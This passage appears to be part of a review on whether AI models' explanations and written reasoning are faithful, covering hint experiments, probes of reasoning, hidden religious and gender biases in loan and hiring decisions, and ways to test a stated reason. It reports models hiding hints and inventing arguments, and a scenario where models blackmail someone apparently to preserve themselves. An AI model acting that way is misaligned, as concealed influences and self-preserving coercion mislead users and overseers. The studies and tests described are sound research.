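There is some evidence that training can make a model's explanations less faithful. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to Olmo-3 models from successive stages of training. The model from the supervised stage followed hints most often but also acknowledged doing so most often. The model from the preference stage followed fewer hints but failed to mention a larger share of those it did follow, often inventing an argument for the hinted answer instead. Chua and Evans had earlier suggested that the judges used in preference training may favour unfaithful replies.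 When they had GPT-4o score pairs of replies, it gave higher scores to the ones that didn't mention the hint, perhaps because deferring to a professor's suggested answer looks like worse reasoning.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

If Emmons and colleagues are right, written reasoning should be less informative on easy questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b in *Reasoning Theater*. At each point in a model's reasoning, they tried to predict its final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's activations, prompted the model to answer immediately, and used another model to identify which answer, if any, the text had reached so far.

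On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the probe could often identify R1's final answer almost from the start, long before a reader could tell it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the probe and the reader improved at about the same pace. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference in pace, where 0 means that the written reasoning keeps up with the model's internal progress. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged behind the model's internal progress even on the hard questions.

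One of the easy questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that would have been right for an older version. When R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, the probe's prediction changed.

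Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative. That may be too harsh, since a student with a strong hunch might also go through the options to check it. The researchers also found that R1 changed direction or reconsidered about half as often per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout. So when R1 writes that it is reconsidering, it often seems uncertain.

These results support Emmons and colleagues fairly well. Written reasoning is more informative on harder problems, at least about how the model gets to its answer. But *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced that answer.

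### A real argument with a hidden cause

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues showed how this happens. They collected 40 cases in which a professor's hint led a small version of R1 to a wrong answer, but the written reasoning never mentioned the professor. They removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the original sentences.

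The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence, so the hint seems to have affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

This reasoning affected the model's answer, since it led the model to the wrong one even without the hint. A reader would follow the actual argument but could not know that the professor's opinion had shaped it.

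A model can also state a reason that has little effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to save themselves. The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers regenerated the reasoning until that idea no longer appeared, the models were about as likely to choose blackmail as before. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

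Hidden influences also affect more ordinary decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one because the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither reply gave religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the replies where the decision had changed.

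Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. In hiring, five favoured women, typically by about 3 to 5 points, without citing gender in their explanations. The researchers use "bias" for any consistent effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair. An unmentioned factor can be legitimate, but the person affected would still receive an incomplete explanation.

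### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

An explanation that leaves something out may still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 60-year-old and says that the patient's age was decisive. The next patient is 45 but otherwise identical. Someone who has seen only the first diagnosis might expect the same answer again, while someone who has read the explanation has reason to expect a different one. In the experiment, other language models made these predictions, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

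NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% of the time with them, the explanations reduce their errors from 20 to 14 in every 100 predictions. The NSG is therefore 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean perfect predictions with explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

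The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations improved predictions for every model, but even the most helpful explanations left about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Some of those errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which had an NSG of 35.6%, a perfect predictor would have reached 77.8%.

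Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. This lowered the NSG by between 1.7 points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5), even when the other model was stronger. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

The advantage may have a simpler cause. A model could explain its answer by considering the case again, and would probably give age and chest pain about the same weight as it did the first time, while another model might weigh them differently. The researchers also randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first, so some of the explanations may have influenced the answers. The advantage is real in either case, but it doesn't require the model to observe its own workings. The introspection experiments tried to test more directly whether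 models can do this.

Some explanations were also much worse than average. Depending on the model, about 5–15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations were least helpful on moral dilemmas like this one (an NSG of 6.0%) and most helpful on diabetes diagnosis (42.8%).

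A high NSG shows that explanations identify factors that affect the model's answers, but they may still misdescribe its steps. An observer who believed Claude's account of carrying would expect it to get other small sums right, and it usually would. The observer would be wrong only about the kinds of mistakes to expect.

Mayne and colleagues developed their measure partly because they expected hint experiments to become less useful as models stopped following hints. That hasn't happened yet with simple hints, since GPT-5.5 followed many of them without reporting that it had.

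### Reports that follow the wording

Models' reports about their own state seem to be less reliable. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) argues that a faithful report should stay the same if the wording around the model changes but its situation doesn't. He had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each action, the models also had to rate how unpleasant their state was from 1 to 7.

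The models could also use a tool described as clearing strain and returning them to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of them had completed the task. A tool that only reported that the system was working had a much smaller effect. Two of the four models still lowered their ratings when Szeider told them to ignore such language and rate only their progress.

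The ratings evidently didn't track progress on the task. Szeider accepts that they might still be faithful if the wording changed some internal state that the models then reported. Similarly, people can feel better after a placebo and accurately say so. Without an independent measure of the models' state, the experiment can't show whether the ratings were faithful.

This is consistent with the results on prediction, because rating one's own state is different from explaining a diagnosis, but it is a reason to ask for explanations in neutral terms. A model that lowers its rating of its own state because a tool promises relief might also agree that debt was decisive because the user asked whether it was.

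### What is the explanation for?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge models' explanations partly by whether they help people make better decisions. They call usefulness a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and say that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that an explanation needs.

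An unfaithful explanation can still be safe to act on, depending on what the person wants to do. Someone who wants to check that 36 + 59 is 95 can follow the column method Claude described, because each step is valid even though Claude didn't use that method. Similarly, a computer can check a proof in Lean without any information about how a model found it.

Readers have to check the steps of an explanation, not just judge how convincing it sounds. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. In the cosine problem, the final step is correct, since 5 times 0.8 is 4, but the 0.8 is wrong. The cosine of 23,423 is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees.

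Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that doctors could ask a model for the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, then decide for themselves. A doctor can assess this evidence without knowing how the model would have chosen. But a hidden influence could still affect which evidence the model presents, just as the professor's hint affected which facts R1 recalled. The doctor should therefore also look for evidence the model left out.

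An unfaithful explanation can also teach a good method. A child who learns to carry from Claude's explanation will be able to add, and would gain little from an accurate account of Claude's features for "near 92" and "ends in 5". The learner can check the method on problems with known answers, including awkward ones such as 99 + 1.

Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict the model's next decision. A hospital that uses a model to assess patients needs to know which details would change the model's assessment. The results on NSG suggest that explanations help people make such predictions on average, but explanations are wrong too often for anyone to rely on a single one.

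The accuracy of a model's explanation matters most to someone who wants the real reason for a decision. If a bank's model rejects an applicant and its explanation lists debt as the reason, the applicant may spend a year paying off the debt. That effort is wasted if the model would have rejected them anyway because of something the explanation left out.

### Testing the reason a model gives

To predict a model's decisions or find the reason for one, it is better to treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and says that the applicant's debt payments of $2,400 a month are too high for an income of $5,000. The application also mentions the applicant's religion, which the model doesn't cite. The bank could test the explanation as follows:

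1. Submit the original application 20 times in separate conversations, because the model may not always make the same decision.
2. Change the cited factor. Reduce the payments to $1,000, leave everything else alone, and submit this version 20 times.
3. Restore the original payments and change an uncited factor. Replace the applicant's religion with another one, and submit this version 20 times.
4. Make a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving a comma, to see how much the decisions vary anyway.
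5. Compare how often the model approves each version.

These invented results show three patterns the bank might find:

| Version | Debt is the reason | Debt and religion both matter | Debt is not the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 20 approved | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Lower debt | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Different religion | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Moved comma | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

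In the second pattern, the model's explanation is true but incomplete. Someone who tested only the debt would miss this, because the debt results are the same in both patterns.

The test can miss a factor that matters. If the applicant also has a poor credit history, the model may reject them whether or not their debt falls, even though both problems count against them. The bank should therefore also change several factors together.

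A change can also alter more than the tester intends. A different first name may suggest a different gender, ethnicity and age at once. Arcuschin and colleagues used another model to check for such problems, and the check removed 42% of the factors they had planned to test.

Detecting a small effect requires many applications. The 3.7-point effect of religion on Claude's decisions amounts to about 93 more approvals in 2,500 applications, which nobody would notice in 20 attempts. To find it, Arcuschin and colleagues compared two versions of each application and looked only at the pairs where the decision changed. If the sentence about religion made no difference, about as many decisions should have changed in each direction. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many shoppers for a similar reason.

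The bank can test only factors that someone thinks of. Researchers with access to a model's activations may be able to spot a suspect explanation without guessing what is missing. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens to track which words a model was likely to produce as it reasoned. They trained a classifier on these patterns to recognise unfaithful reasoning. On five sets of questions answered by a Qwen model, it scored an average of 0.749, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model that judged only the written text averaged about 0.575.

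The classifier needs examples that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and it was much less accurate on difficult biology questions. It also doesn't identify the real reason for a decision. A bank could use it to choose which decisions to investigate, then test the likely factors by changing them. A rejected applicant usually can't do either, because they have no access to the bank's model.
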